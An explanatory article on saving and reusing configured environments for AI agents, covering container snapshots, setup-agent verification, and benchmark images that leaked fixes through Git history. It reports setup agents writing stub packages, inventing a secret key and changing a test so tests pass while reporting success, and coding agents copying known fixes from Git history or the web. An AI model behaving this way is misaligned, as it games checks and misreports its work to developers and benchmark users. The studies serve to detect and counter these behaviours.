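# Snapshots of Configured Agent Environments: Reproducibility, Leaked State and Safe Reuse

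## What is saved when an agent's environment is frozen

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Agents that write or repair software run these commands in an environment, which consists of the operating system, packages, files, settings, running processes and network access. Preparing an environment takes time, and most of the preparation is the same for every run, so developers save a working environment as a snapshot and start later runs from that copy.

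Suppose a developer wants agents to practise fixing bugs in a Python web project. A setup agent installs and configures the environment. It downloads the code, installs a compiler that one dependency needs, switches database drivers when the first one fails, and runs the project's tests, which pass. The developer saves the resulting environment and starts a thousand copies of it, called clones, to train a new model, compare existing models on the same bug, and do daily work on the project. The clones don't have to repeat the installation, but they all contain whatever the abandoned driver left on the disk.

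A thousand is modest compared with the more than 380,000 isolated environments that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, runs at once on its agent-training platform, according to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026).

### Containers, images, layers and digests

Much of this copying relies on containers. A container is an isolated set of processes that has its own filesystem but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. It starts from a stored image. Under the common standard, maintained by the Open Container Initiative, an image includes a manifest describing its contents, a filesystem stored as a series of layers, and a configuration. The configuration holds the command to run at start-up and the environment variables, which are named values, such as a search path or a database address, that programs read when they start.

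A layer is one recorded set of file changes. In the example in Docker's *Understanding the image layers*, the first layer adds basic commands and a package manager, the second installs Python, the third adds the project's list of requirements, the fourth installs the packages on that list, and the fifth adds the source code. Layers never change once made. When a container starts, the software stacks them into a single view and gives the container its own writable directory, which holds all its changes. Many containers can therefore run from one set of layers without altering it. A later layer can hide a file, but the earlier layer still holds it, so a password added in one layer and deleted in a later one remains in the image.

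People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `nginx:latest`, which the publisher can move to different contents. A digest is a cryptographic hash of the contents, so any change to them produces a different digest. A tag can also cover several images at once. Docker's *Image digests* gives the example of a tag that points to a list of images, one for each kind of processor, each with its own digest. Two researchers who pull the same tag at the same time, one on an ARM laptop and the other on an Intel server, can therefore end up running different images.

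### Building, committing and saving memory

The tidiest way to save an environment is to build an image from written instructions and pinned inputs, such as a Dockerfile with a lock file that fixes each package's version. The build tool follows the instructions and records the resulting files as layers. The image contains those layers and whatever the base image already held. It contains no running processes, and files left over from a developer's experiments are excluded unless an instruction copies them in.

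A running container can also be saved after a person working by hand, or a setup agent, has made changes inside it. The command `docker container commit` turns the accumulated changes into a new layer. Docker pauses the container's processes during the copy to reduce the risk of corrupted data, but it does not save their running state, so a container started from the new image launches a fresh process. The configured environment variables carry over, but a variable that the agent set only in its shell session is lost, so a project can pass its tests before the commit and fail them afterward. The commit also leaves out mounted volumes, which are storage attached from outside the container. If the project keeps its database on a volume, the commit saves the database program but not its records.

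Hosting companies offer snapshots similar to the commit. Modal stores a filesystem snapshot as the difference from the base image and also leaves out mounted volumes. E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* preserve files but not running processes, because the environment reboots from the saved disk.

A memory snapshot also includes the running processes and the contents of their memory. Some tools do this for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines, saves the machine's memory and the state of its emulated hardware, but the user has to manage the disk files. Other tools do it for containers. Podman, a container program similar to Docker, uses a Linux tool named CRIU to save a container's processes and reconstruct them later. The hosted service described in AWS's *Working with snapshots* saves both disk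 and memory. It captures every process that the application launched, including background services and scheduled jobs, along with open files and network connections. A clone resumes where the build stopped. Identifiers, secrets and random-number state generated before that point are the same in every clone.

A snapshot saves only one end of a network connection, while the computer at the other end keeps running. By default, Podman does not checkpoint a container with established TCP connections. E2B drops connections to outside clients when it pauses an environment, whether or not it saves the memory. Saving memory also limits where a snapshot can be restored. According to Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots*, a user cannot restore such a snapshot onto a different processor architecture or a different version of the sandbox runtime, and an ordinary cluster upgrade can change the runtime version.

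| | Image built from a recipe | Committed container | Memory snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Base image plus what the instructions produce | The container's whole filesystem | Usually the whole disk; Firecracker leaves disk files to the user |
| Mounted volumes | No | No | Depends on the tool |
| Environment variables | Those in the base image and recipe | Those in the container's configuration | Also those held by running processes |
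| Running processes | No | No | Yes |
| Open connections | No | No | Local end at most; often needs reconnecting |
| Outside services | No | No | No |

The bottom row is the same across the table because no copy of a machine includes the other machines it communicated with. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring a snapshot taken before this work removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. The remote database is outside the recovery boundary, meaning it is not part of the state that a restore brings back.

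Their system, Planarian, extends that boundary with a proxy between the agent and the database. Before each change, the proxy records the old values. On a rollback, it reverses the changes, latest first, and then restores the local files and processes. It refuses any request it could not reverse. The prototype handles SQL database operations. Every other kind of service would need its own reversal rules, and a sent email has no old value to restore.

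Files and processes inside the boundary can also become inconsistent with each other. If a restore returns the files to an earlier state but leaves the current process running, the process acts on file contents that are no longer on disk. Dong and colleagues therefore save both at the same moment, between the agent's actions.

### Why developers freeze environments

The most obvious reason to take a snapshot is to save setup time. Vercel, another hosting company, offers snapshots so that customers can install dependencies and build a project once, then reuse the result across isolated runs. Installation time matters more when the same environment has to start hundreds of times in an hour.

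Comparisons between agents also require a common starting point. If one agent starts with a newer library than another, a difference in their scores may come from the library. Some reinforcement-learning methods depend on a common starting point because they start a group of attempts at one task from the same initial state, score the finished attempts and train the model on the scores.

Developers also want to branch from the middle of a task. An agent may install the dependencies successfully and then make a bad edit to the code. If a snapshot was taken just after the installation, the agent can discard the edit and keep the packages. Tree search does this repeatedly, returning to earlier points and trying a different action from each.

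Dong and colleagues measured how long it takes to return an agent to an earlier state on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repositories. Copying the project's files back, restarting the agent and replaying its earlier commands took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and replaying commands took 51%, so a filesystem snapshot alone would have saved little time. A self-hosted copy of E2B, which restores a whole virtual machine with its memory, took 424.7 milliseconds.

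The DeltaBox system needed 1.86 milliseconds. At each save, it freezes the current writable layer, puts an empty one on top, and keeps a suspended duplicate of the agent's process. To go back, it switches to the old layers and copies the suspended process, which shares its memory with the copy until one of them writes to it. If the suspended process is no longer available, DeltaBox restores from a saved file, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

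The developers made these measurements on their own system, and part of the speed comes from restoring less. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one virtual machine, where they share the kernel and all files outside the managed project directory. A rollback leaves both untouched. The user's gain also depends on how long the language model takes to reply, because a system can save state while it waits. In one tree-search test by Guo and colleagues, full snapshots had ten times the overhead of Planarian's incremental ones, but the whole run took only 9% longer.

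The last reason is that an image holds the installed files themselves. If a package's author withdraws it from the public registry, a container can still start from the old image, but a recipe that downloads the package will fail.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Developers call an environment reproducible if they can start the same saved bits again, rebuild it so that it behaves the same, or rebuild it so that it is identical bit for bit. A digest ensures only the first, and only for as long as somebody keeps the image.

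Docker's own demonstration of the commit command shows that an image's history can omit how its software was installed. The reader starts an Ubuntu container, installs the JavaScript runtime Node.js with `apt update && apt install -y nodejs`, and commits the result. The image's history then lists a new layer of 126 MB. Under "created by" it gives `/bin/bash`, the shell in which the work took place, and the only hint of the contents is the comment "Add node", which the reader typed. Anyone with the digest can run this copy of Node.js, but the history does not include the command that installed it. In its manual page for the commit command, Docker recommends a Dockerfile for images that people intend to share.

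The install command alone would not be enough to reproduce the environment, because it doesn't specify a version. Next year it will install whatever version Ubuntu's package archive then offers, which may not work with the project. Pinning the version brings the rebuilt environment's behaviour closer to the original, but the bits can still differ. For example, if the build writes the current time into a file, the digest changes even though the program behaves exactly as before.

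An identical copy of an image can still behave differently later, for example if a certificate inside it expires or a remote service that the tests call changes its replies. To rerun a published evaluation, it is usually best to have the original image and a record of the outside services it used. Replacing a vulnerable library in that image, or confirming that it contains what its maker claims, requires the recipe it was built from.

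### What nobody looked at

When the setup agent's tests pass, the developer learns that certain functions returned the expected results on that machine, but the snapshot saves far more than those functions touched. Agent Sandbox is a project for running agents on the Kubernetes container platform. In the tutorial in its documentation, *Snapshots*, the reader writes `session_active` to a file in the temporary directory, takes a snapshot, suspends the environment and resumes it. The file comes back intact. That is the desired result in the tutorial, but the software cannot distinguish this file from an access token in the same directory or from the solution to the next agent's task. The project also describes how to capture one prepared environment, including its memory, and start a pool of others from it, each with the same leftovers.

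Testing an environment leaves compiled files, caches and temporary data in it. Dong and colleagues treat these as contamination, so DeltaBox takes a snapshot before the tests, keeps the result and restores the earlier state. The developer in the opening example followed the more usual order, running the tests and then saving the environment. Most of what the tests left will be harmless. State leakage begins when the leftovers include information or authority that a later run should not have, and the developer has no reason to look for it if the tests pass.

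## Images committed by setup agents, and what their tests verify

RepoLaunch, a Microsoft system that sets up software projects automatically, commits a container as an image once enough of the project's tests pass. Li, Li and colleagues built it because researchers need more environments than people can prepare by hand (*RepoLaunch*, 2026). They used it to create 1,077 bug-fixing tasks from 431 repositories, and the developers of the language model GLM-5 also made tasks with it. Every attempt at a task starts from its committed image, so a mistake the setup agent made in that image affects all attempts at the task.

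### From base image to commit

A preparation agent first reads the repository's file list and configuration files, then chooses a base image, which holds a minimal operating system and the basic tools for one programming language. It starts a container from that image and copies the code in. It then gives the setup agent the relevant files and written advice on how projects in that language usually build and run their tests.

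The setup agent installs the dependencies and compiles the code. It can run any shell command inside the container and search the web to look up errors. On Linux it can take up to 60 steps, and each command can run for up to 30 minutes. After attempting the build, the agent looks for the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work. If most pass, it hands the container to a verifying agent.

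The verifying agent is there to catch false reports of success, which language models sometimes produce. It searches the command history for test commands that give a separate result for each test. It accepts the build if most tests pass and the tests of core functions pass, especially integration tests, which run several parts of the program together. RepoLaunch then commits the container. If the verifying agent rejects the build, the setup agent gets a report of the failure and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

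Requiring every test to pass would reject many sound environments, because real projects often contain tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the installation. But under the majority rule, a package that only a few tests use can be missing from an accepted image. A language model also decides which functions count as core.

Li and colleagues tested RepoLaunch on 152 tasks in eight languages, taken from existing benchmarks. For each repository they chose three versions as far apart in time as possible, because old versions often need packages that have since changed. RepoLaunch built 120 of the 152 (78.9%, which the paper's abstract gives as 78%). The success rate ranged from 70% for Rust to 84% for JavaScript and TypeScript. SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, built 95.

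These benchmark tasks also allow a harder check, because each comes with a known bug fix and tests that people have confirmed fail before the fix and pass after it. To reproduce that pattern, the environment must be complete, the project must recompile after a change, and the agent's program for reading the test output must work correctly. RepoLaunch reproduced the pattern for 98 of its 120 builds. Some of the other 22 environments may be sound, because the failure could lie in the agent's program instead.

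Human reviewers examined 100 builds that the verifying agent had accepted and found two incomplete. A later agent in the pipeline caught both. If the 100 were a random sample, the true rate of incomplete builds could still be as high as about 7%. The paper reports this examination in one sentence and doesn't give the reviewers' criteria. A reviewer who looks for missing components may not notice a component that the setup agent itself wrote.

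RepoLaunch built 129 of the 152 tasks with an optional file editor and 120 without it, but a higher pass rate does not always mean a better image. Li and colleagues leave the editor out by default because the setup agent might repair the bug that later agents are supposed to fix. Without the editor, the agent can still edit files through the shell.

### A Dockerfile reconstructed from layers

After the commit, another agent selects from the command history a minimal set of commands for recompiling the project when its code changes, and runs them in the container to check that they work. That container already has the compiler, the packages and everything else the setup agent left behind, so the check doesn't test whether the commands would work on a clean base image.

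RepoLaunch can also reconstruct a Dockerfile from the layers of the committed image. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so the same layers always give the same Dockerfile. But the history of a committed image can omit the commands that produced a layer, as in Docker's Node.js example, so the reconstructed Dockerfile can restore files without establishing where they came from.

Suppose the setup agent could not install a package and instead wrote a small module with the same name. The committed layer contains that module as an ordinary file. If the reconstructed Dockerfile restores the layer's contents, it restores the module too, and the tests pass again. This second pass adds no evidence about the package, because the tests ran on the same files both times.

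In a rebuild from sources, the build tool starts from the base image and downloads each package from its registry. If a package isn't in the registry, the build stops. A module the agent wrote itself can still end up in the rebuilt image if the recipe copies it in or contains a command that writes it, but a reviewer can then find it by reading the recipe. A rebuild can also fail because a package version has been withdrawn, for example, so a failure does not prove that the original image was faulty. In *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the setup agent saves its steps and checks in a form that later agents can replay from a clean environment.

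### Rebuilding without running the tests

*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and ByteDance, presents a system that produces a Dockerfile and builds it. The system is designed around a problem with failed commands. A command can fail and still change packages or files, and if the setup agent carries on from there, its working environment may depend on those changes. The Dockerfile would need the same command to reproduce them, but a Docker build stops at the first command that fails.

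Repo2Run commits the container before each command that could change it. If the command returns an error, the system restores the saved state and leaves the command out of the record. Commands that only read files, such as `cat`, need no snapshot. Once the environment passes its check, a program translates the recorded commands into a Dockerfile by fixed rules. For example, a shell command that sets an environment variable becomes an `ENV` instruction, because each `RUN` instruction opens a new shell and the variable would otherwise be lost. The program also records the version of each installed package.

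Hu and colleagues tried this on 420 Python repositories from 2024, and all 420 Dockerfiles built. When they instead asked the language model to write each Dockerfile from its own complete command history, only 82 built. These failures would not have shown up in the original containers, where the software was already installed. Removing rollback made less difference, with 407 Dockerfiles still building.

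The check on the finished environment is much weaker than the check on the Dockerfile. Hu and colleagues count an environment as successful if the tests can run, whether or not they pass, and 361 of the 420 repositories (86.0%) met this standard. The readiness check in the released code runs `pytest --collect-only`, which makes the Python testing tool pytest import the test files and list their tests without running any.

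Collecting the tests reveals a missing package if a test file imports it at the top, but not a missing database or a library version that loads normally and then fails when a test calls one of its functions.

Li and colleagues call this standard too lax. When they compared Repo2Run with RepoLaunch, they counted a Repo2Run build as successful only if more than half of the tests passed. Repo2Run met that standard on 25 of 42 Python tasks (60%), and RepoLaunch succeeded on 33. Their comparison used different repositories and a different language model from the original evaluation, so the stricter standard cannot account for the whole difference between 86% and 60%.

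### Static checks and real imports

An even lighter method is static analysis, which inspects the code without running it. EnvBench, a benchmark for setup agents, uses pyright, a static analysis tool, to look for imports that have no matching package in the environment. Because pyright does not load the packages, it does not detect a package that is installed but fails to load, for instance because a system library is missing.

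*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an inspection inside the container, using 100 Python repositories from EnvBench's collection. In environments prepared by EnvBench's own setup tool, 90% of the repositories passed the static check, but only 38% passed when an agent tried to import the dependencies. The 38% may reflect more than imports, because it matches the weakest tool's pass rate under the full inspection, which also covers documented commands and tests. SetupX passed 92% under that inspection, 54 percentage points more than the weakest tool.

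The full inspection uses two agents. A prosecutor agent imports the core dependencies with the Python interpreter that the setup agent configured. It then tries some of the commands in the project's README file, runs the tests and lists the faults it suspects. A judge agent runs one or two commands to check each suspected fault. If the judge confirms at least one, the setup fails. The judge dismisses suspected faults that involve optional dependencies or have causes outside the environment.

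Zhou and colleagues applied the same inspection to three specialised setup tools, including EnvBench's. The tools' own success signals were a completed Dockerfile build, an installation command that returned no error, and a test runner that exited normally. Success rates based on these signals were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those based on the inspection.

SetupX, a setup system built by Zhou and colleagues, scores 92%, compared with 73% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It commits the container before trying a repair from its database of past fixes, and it can go back through several saved states if a conflict appears later. Repo2Run's rollback misses such conflicts when the command that caused them returned no error. However, the same language model set up the environments and inspected them, and the designers of SetupX also designed the inspection. The 92% therefore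 depends on a model's judgement of what counts as a setup fault.

For a smaller set of 22 projects that span several repositories, three people rated each result. One project was a Python client for the database TerminusDB, whose integration tests need a running database server. The coding agent Qwen Code started the server, collected 1,499 tests and stopped without running the integration tests. SetupX started the server and ran an integration test file, in which 122 tests passed and five were skipped. Qwen Code's environment may have passed them too, but its setup provided no evidence of this.

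Another project, the business software ERPNext, shows that a successful import can prove little. The latest version of its framework, Frappe, required Python 3.14, but the container had Python 3.11. SetupX installed Python 3.13 and an older release of Frappe. Both `import frappe` and `import erpnext` then worked, but pytest reported 171 errors when it collected the tests, and the database ERPNext needs never started.

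Leftovers from an earlier setup can also interfere with a later one, a problem called state leakage. When Qwen Code set up MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats, it found port 80 occupied by a process left over from Saleor, an online-shop project in the same evaluation. A test that checked only whether port 80 was in use would have passed, even though the process using it belonged to Saleor.

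### Repositories with an unobtainable dependency

These checks test whether software loads or runs, and an imitation package can do both. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, November 2026), a supervised student report from Uppsala University, examines what setup agents do when they cannot obtain the real package. It uses four small repositories, each of which needs a hypothetical package and has a `CONTRIBUTING.md` file explaining where that package would normally come from.

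In `flowlog`, the package is on a private server that requires credentials the agent does not have. In `sentinelclaim`, it is on a server that only machines inside the company network can reach. The package for `feedpin` is part of a vendor's development kit, which customers must get from the vendor, for example after registering. For `certpin`, the download fails because the container does not trust the server's security certificate.

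In all four cases, the agent should report that the environment cannot be configured. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a replacement for the package or changes the tests, and Matter classifies either as fabrication. A grader can therefore detect fabrication by checking whether the tests pass, without relying on the agent's account of the run. This check may miss attempts in which the agent wrote a replacement that failed the tests.

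Matter first ran the probes in Repo2Run and SetupX without any rule against replacing a dependency. Repo2Run's prompt only prohibited changing test functions to make them pass. When a normal installation failed, the agents wrote stubs, small stand-in modules that provide the names and results the tests expect without the real functionality. This happened in almost every run, with models from four developers, and both systems reported success.

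Matter also modified four real projects from the SetupX benchmark. In three of them, it removed a component available from a public source, and SetupX recovered the right one each time. In the fourth, `nonebot2`, it added a test that checked a signature against a secret key missing from the repository. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected signature to match. Anyone who started from a snapshot of that container would get a security test that passes with the invented key.

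Matter then added a rule that prohibited the agent from writing, imitating or reimplementing an unavailable dependency and required it to report that the environment could not be configured. These experiments used SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus. Without the rule, the agent fabricated the dependency in all 16 runs. With the rule in the prompt, it did so in 15 of 24. Of the other nine, five ended in a refusal and four reached the step limit.

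The difference is statistically significant, but the rate of fabrication varied with the prompt. Fabrication occurred in six of eight runs with the original prompt, three of eight with a shortened one, and six of eight when Matter padded the shortened prompt back to the original length. Eight runs per prompt are too few to establish that the shorter prompt helped.

The rule had less effect when it was in `CONTRIBUTING.md`. Of 24 runs, 21 fabricated the dependency, compared with all 24 when the file contained neutral text, a difference that could be due to chance. Many agents never opened the file, so Matter ran a follow-up in which the system displayed it at the first step, and nine of 12 runs still fabricated the dependency. All 12 follow-up runs with the rule in the prompt also fabricated it, compared with 15 of 24 earlier, which is a reason not to treat any of these rates as precise.

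Some agents mentioned the rule immediately before breaking it. In a `feedpin` run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to create a stub, then checked whether it could reach the internal package server. When it could not, it wrote the vendor's kit as a new Python package and called this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." In a `sentinelclaim` run, the agent recognised that it should report a failure, but then decided that writing the package only supplied what the project required. Matter cautions that these texts may not reveal why the agents acted as they did.

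### A direct rule and a way to stop

Matter built a simpler system, MinimalSetupAgent, to test countermeasures separately. The agent can run shell commands or finish with an explanation. When a run ends, the software copies the run's final state into a fresh container without network access and runs the tests there.

Matter also made `sentinelclaim` and `certpin` more realistic, because one agent had said that a repository looked like a test setup. Each combination of model and countermeasure had 16 runs across these two probes. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent fabricated the dependency.

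| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also prohibits replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule, the reporting tool and an automatic end after a report | 0 | 0 |

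The reporting tool alone had no effect because no agent used it. The general policy prohibited fake data but did not mention packages. A policy that explicitly mentioned replacing dependencies made a large difference, especially when combined with the tool.

With only the direct rule in the prompt, 13 of the Qwen3.5-Plus runs avoided fabrication, but all 13 ran to the 60-step limit. When the agent also had the reporting tool, which ended the run when used, 15 of 16 runs ended with a report of failure and one reached the limit.

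The drop from 16 fabrications to none is far larger than chance would explain. The drop from three to none is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the full combination works better than the direct rule alone. Zero fabrications in 16 runs is also compatible with a true fabrication rate of about 20%. Matter did not test the rule and the reporting tool together without the automatic end.

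The same text worked less well when Matter added it to the existing systems, SetupX and Repo2Run. Without the countermeasure, each fabricated the dependency in 15 of 16 runs. Both systems read the agent's chosen action from its written reply, so Matter first added reporting as another action the agent could write. With both additions, SetupX fabricated the dependency in 7 of 16 runs and Repo2Run in all 16.

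Next, Matter changed the interface so that the model made every request, including a report of failure, through structured tool calls like those in MinimalSetupAgent. Fabrication in SetupX fell to none of 16 runs, but Repo2Run still fabricated in 13. Repo2Run's prompt strongly encourages the agent to make the tests pass, and the system reminds it of this aim after every step. The count fell to zero only after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. Because Matter made both changes together, we don't know the effect of each.

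In every graded run with the countermeasure, the agent still correctly configured a control repository that could be set up from its documentation. But there was only one such repository, and the experiments in Repo2Run and SetupX used a single model. A developer who copies the rule into another system would have to test it there, both with a package that can't be obtained and with a project whose packages are all available.

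The probes are impossible by design, so their fabrication rates do not apply to ordinary repositories. Hu and colleagues examined 59 projects that Repo2Run could not set up and found only one that failed because of a missing access token. Li and colleagues attributed up to 4.6% of RepoLaunch's failed builds in any one language to missing API keys, and up to 9.9% to a missing database or Docker server. Cases like these give an agent a reason to fabricate, but the figures cover only recorded failures. If an agent had fabricated the missing component and the tests had passed, the project would have counted as a success.

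### What a later user can assume

A verified environment is one that passed a stated check at a stated time, and "verified" means only that. When a setup agent's tests pass, a later user can assume that the versions of those tests in the container returned the expected results with the modules installed there. If the agent collected the tests but did not run them, the user can assume only that the test files loaded.

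The user also has to compare the test files with the original repository to confirm that the tests are the project's own, since the agent in the `nonebot2` case changed one. Repo2Run prohibits its agent from editing the original test files, which prevents this change but not a stub elsewhere. For an image accepted under a majority rule, the user needs the list of failed tests as well, because hundreds of passing tests are of little use to a developer working on payments if every payment test failed.

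Matter could treat a pass as proof of fabrication only because no legitimate setup existed. In an ordinary repository, a good imitation of a package can give the same test result as the real one, so rerunning the tests or having another agent import the modules won't show which is installed. An audit before reuse can instead compare the installed files with the publisher's.

The difference matters most when later work depends on functions that the tests barely exercise. Suppose an agent fixes a program that uses the vendor's kit from the `feedpin` probe, but the environment has a stub in place of the kit. The fix has to match the stub's behaviour to pass, so it may fail with the real kit. If developers train a model in a thousand clones of that environment, they reward it for writing code that suits the stub.

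If a setup agent replaced a package it couldn't install with a stub, its command history can show the failed installation followed by a command that writes a module with the same name. A committed image may not include that history, so a user who receives only the image may have to find the stub among thousands of installed files.

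## Benchmark images that contained the answers

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real bugs that human programmers have already fixed. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that resolved it. The agent receives the report and the project as it stood just before that change, and it succeeds if its version passes the tests that came with the human fix. Many of the benchmark's images could also contain the human fix in the project's Git history, until the maintainers repaired the images in 2025.

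Most software projects use Git to record their versions. Each saved version, called a commit, has its own hash and a link to the commit before it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published ready-made SWE-bench images, reproduces the setup script for one task from the web framework Django. The script downloads the repository with `git clone`, returns the files to the commit before the fix with `git reset --hard`, deletes the link to the online copy with `git remote remove origin`, and installs the project. Docker saves the result as the top layer of the task's image. This layer took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was Git history.

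### A project with three commits

Suppose a project has three commits. Commit A contains the bug, B fixes it, and C adds an unrelated feature and is tagged `v2.0`. Cloning the project copies all three commits and leaves three names pointing to C: the local branch `main`, the tag `v2.0`, and `origin/main`, which records where the online branch was.

The command `git reset --hard A` moves `main` back to A and makes the project's files match it. An ordinary `git log` now starts at A and works backwards, so it doesn't list B or C. Both commits are still in the `.git` directory, and `git log --all` finds them because it starts from every branch and tag. Removing the remote deletes `origin/main`, but the tag still leads to C, and C leads back to B. The agent can then print the fix with `git show B`.

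Without the tag, the agent could look in the reflog, where Git records the commits a branch has pointed to. If the reflog were empty too, `git fsck --lost-found` could still find B and C on the disk until Git cleaned them up. None of this needs a network connection.

### The discovery in SWE-bench Verified

When Epoch AI published its images, it noted that tags and leftover commits were a risk, but thought the models of the time were unlikely to exploit them. It kept the full history so that its images would match those built by the original scripts.

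In 2025, an agent did exploit it in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. While fixing a bug in version 5.2.4 of the testing tool pytest, the agent searched the Git history and found the later fix. It then noted that newer versions had already solved the problem and that it should make the same change.

Members of the SWE-bench team explained the flaw on Hacker News, a technology forum. They thought their code removed the later history, but it did not. They had also read many records of agents' runs without noticing the problem, which they said only recent models had begun to exploit. They fixed the build code and began releasing new images without the later commits.

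One team member wrote that the flaw had affected "a tiny fraction of existing agents in a tiny fraction of their runs". Another participant replied that the team had described its check of past runs as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to examine them. The estimate may be right, but such a search can't establish it.

### Old copies and unrepaired build code

Several other benchmarks had the same flaw. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the AI company Poolside found it in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger models, but it had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. The model had been reading the fixes in the Git history. Somebody had reported this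 flaw the year before.

Adams and colleagues found the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the later branches were gone but the tags remained. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the problem, but anyone who rebuilt them from the benchmark's build code would reintroduce it.

The reverse happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. It was still running copies of SWE-bench images that it had stored before the maintainers repaired them. The team could have used a digest to identify exactly which image it was running, but not to find out that the image contained a task's solution.

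SWE-bench Multilingual images contained answers because of an incomplete repair. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) found that the build code removed later history from Python projects, but removed only the remote from projects in other languages, leaving their later history in place. An agent could use the number of a pull request (a proposed change to the project) in the task description to find the fix.

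Attempts to save disk space can also cause the leak. The company LogicStar considered storing one recent clone of each project and checking out the right commit for every task, but rejected the idea because every image would then contain commits made after its task. Instead, it ordered the tasks chronologically, so that each image adds only the changes since the previous one.

### Cursor's audit

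Agents can also find fixes on the web, because the projects are public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, reports an audit of both routes. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer. The auditing agent saw the bug report and everything the model did, but not whether the run passed.

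According to the audit, the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful solutions. Across all 731 runs, it found the fix on the web in 57% and took it from the image's Git history in 9%, or roughly 66 runs.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes restricted. It replaced each project's history with a single new commit and blocked network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each route contributed to these drops.

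The 63% share of copied solutions overstates how much copying raised Opus's score. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The actual drop was much smaller, so the model could evidently solve many of them without help.

The drop may not measure copying alone, either. The restricted environment also removed older commits and web pages that an agent could have used legitimately. It may still have left agents one way to copy, because Cursor's restricted network allowed package registries. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download another release of a project from a package registry to read its source code.

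### Removing only the later history

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division tested the image separately in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). They ran models on SWE-bench Pro with its public images, then with versions that had identical project files but no later commit history. Each model attempted the 731 tasks five times. The table shows the three models with the clearest reported effect. Its last column counts only tasks that a model solved after using `git show` to open the exact commit containing the fix.

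| Model | Public images | Later history removed | Tasks solved after opening the fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 4.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 5.33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 4.32% |

The last column is a lower bound on exposure, because an agent can also see the fix through `git log -p` or in a later commit that repeats it. But some agents that opened the fix would have solved the task anyway, which is probably why GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than its exposure would suggest. Most other models' scores barely changed, but whether a model uses the leak may depend on the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues told two Qwen models to inspect the Git history, access to the later commits raised their scores by 17.13% and 21.12%.

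The prompt may also explain why two studies measured different drops in Opus 4.6's score. In Jain's comparison, it lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro with both routes restricted, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of almost seven points from removing the history alone. Gupta and colleagues' prompts encouraged Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls, which gives an agent more chances to explore the history. Jain likewise found more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt told the model not to stop working. The data company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

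Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, using one agent program with eight models. Their standard setup blocks the web, so an agent that loses the history can't look for the fix online. Scores fell by 8.0 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash, and no model improved. They ran each configuration only once, so Qwen's drop, which amounts to six tasks, could be chance.

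The balance between the two routes also varies. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model 60 attempts with the Git history intact and the network open. It passed 39, compared with 30 under isolation. It used a shortcut in 19 of the 39 successes. Seventeen of these runs took the fix from the Git history and seven fetched code from the network, so at least five did both. The Git history in the image was the main source here, unlike in Cursor's audit, though 60 attempts are too few to say much about other models.

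### Training on an image with the fix inside

Researchers can correct a benchmark score inflated by a leak by running the test again, but a leak during training changes the model. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on images that still contained Git history from after the starting commit. The share of the model's attempts that used a Git command to reach past that commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The shortcut raised the average reward by 0.30, on tasks where a correct solution earns 1.

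The low initial rate gave no protection, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward. The trained model learns to look for answers, and cleaning the images afterwards does not undo that. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a model must be retrained.

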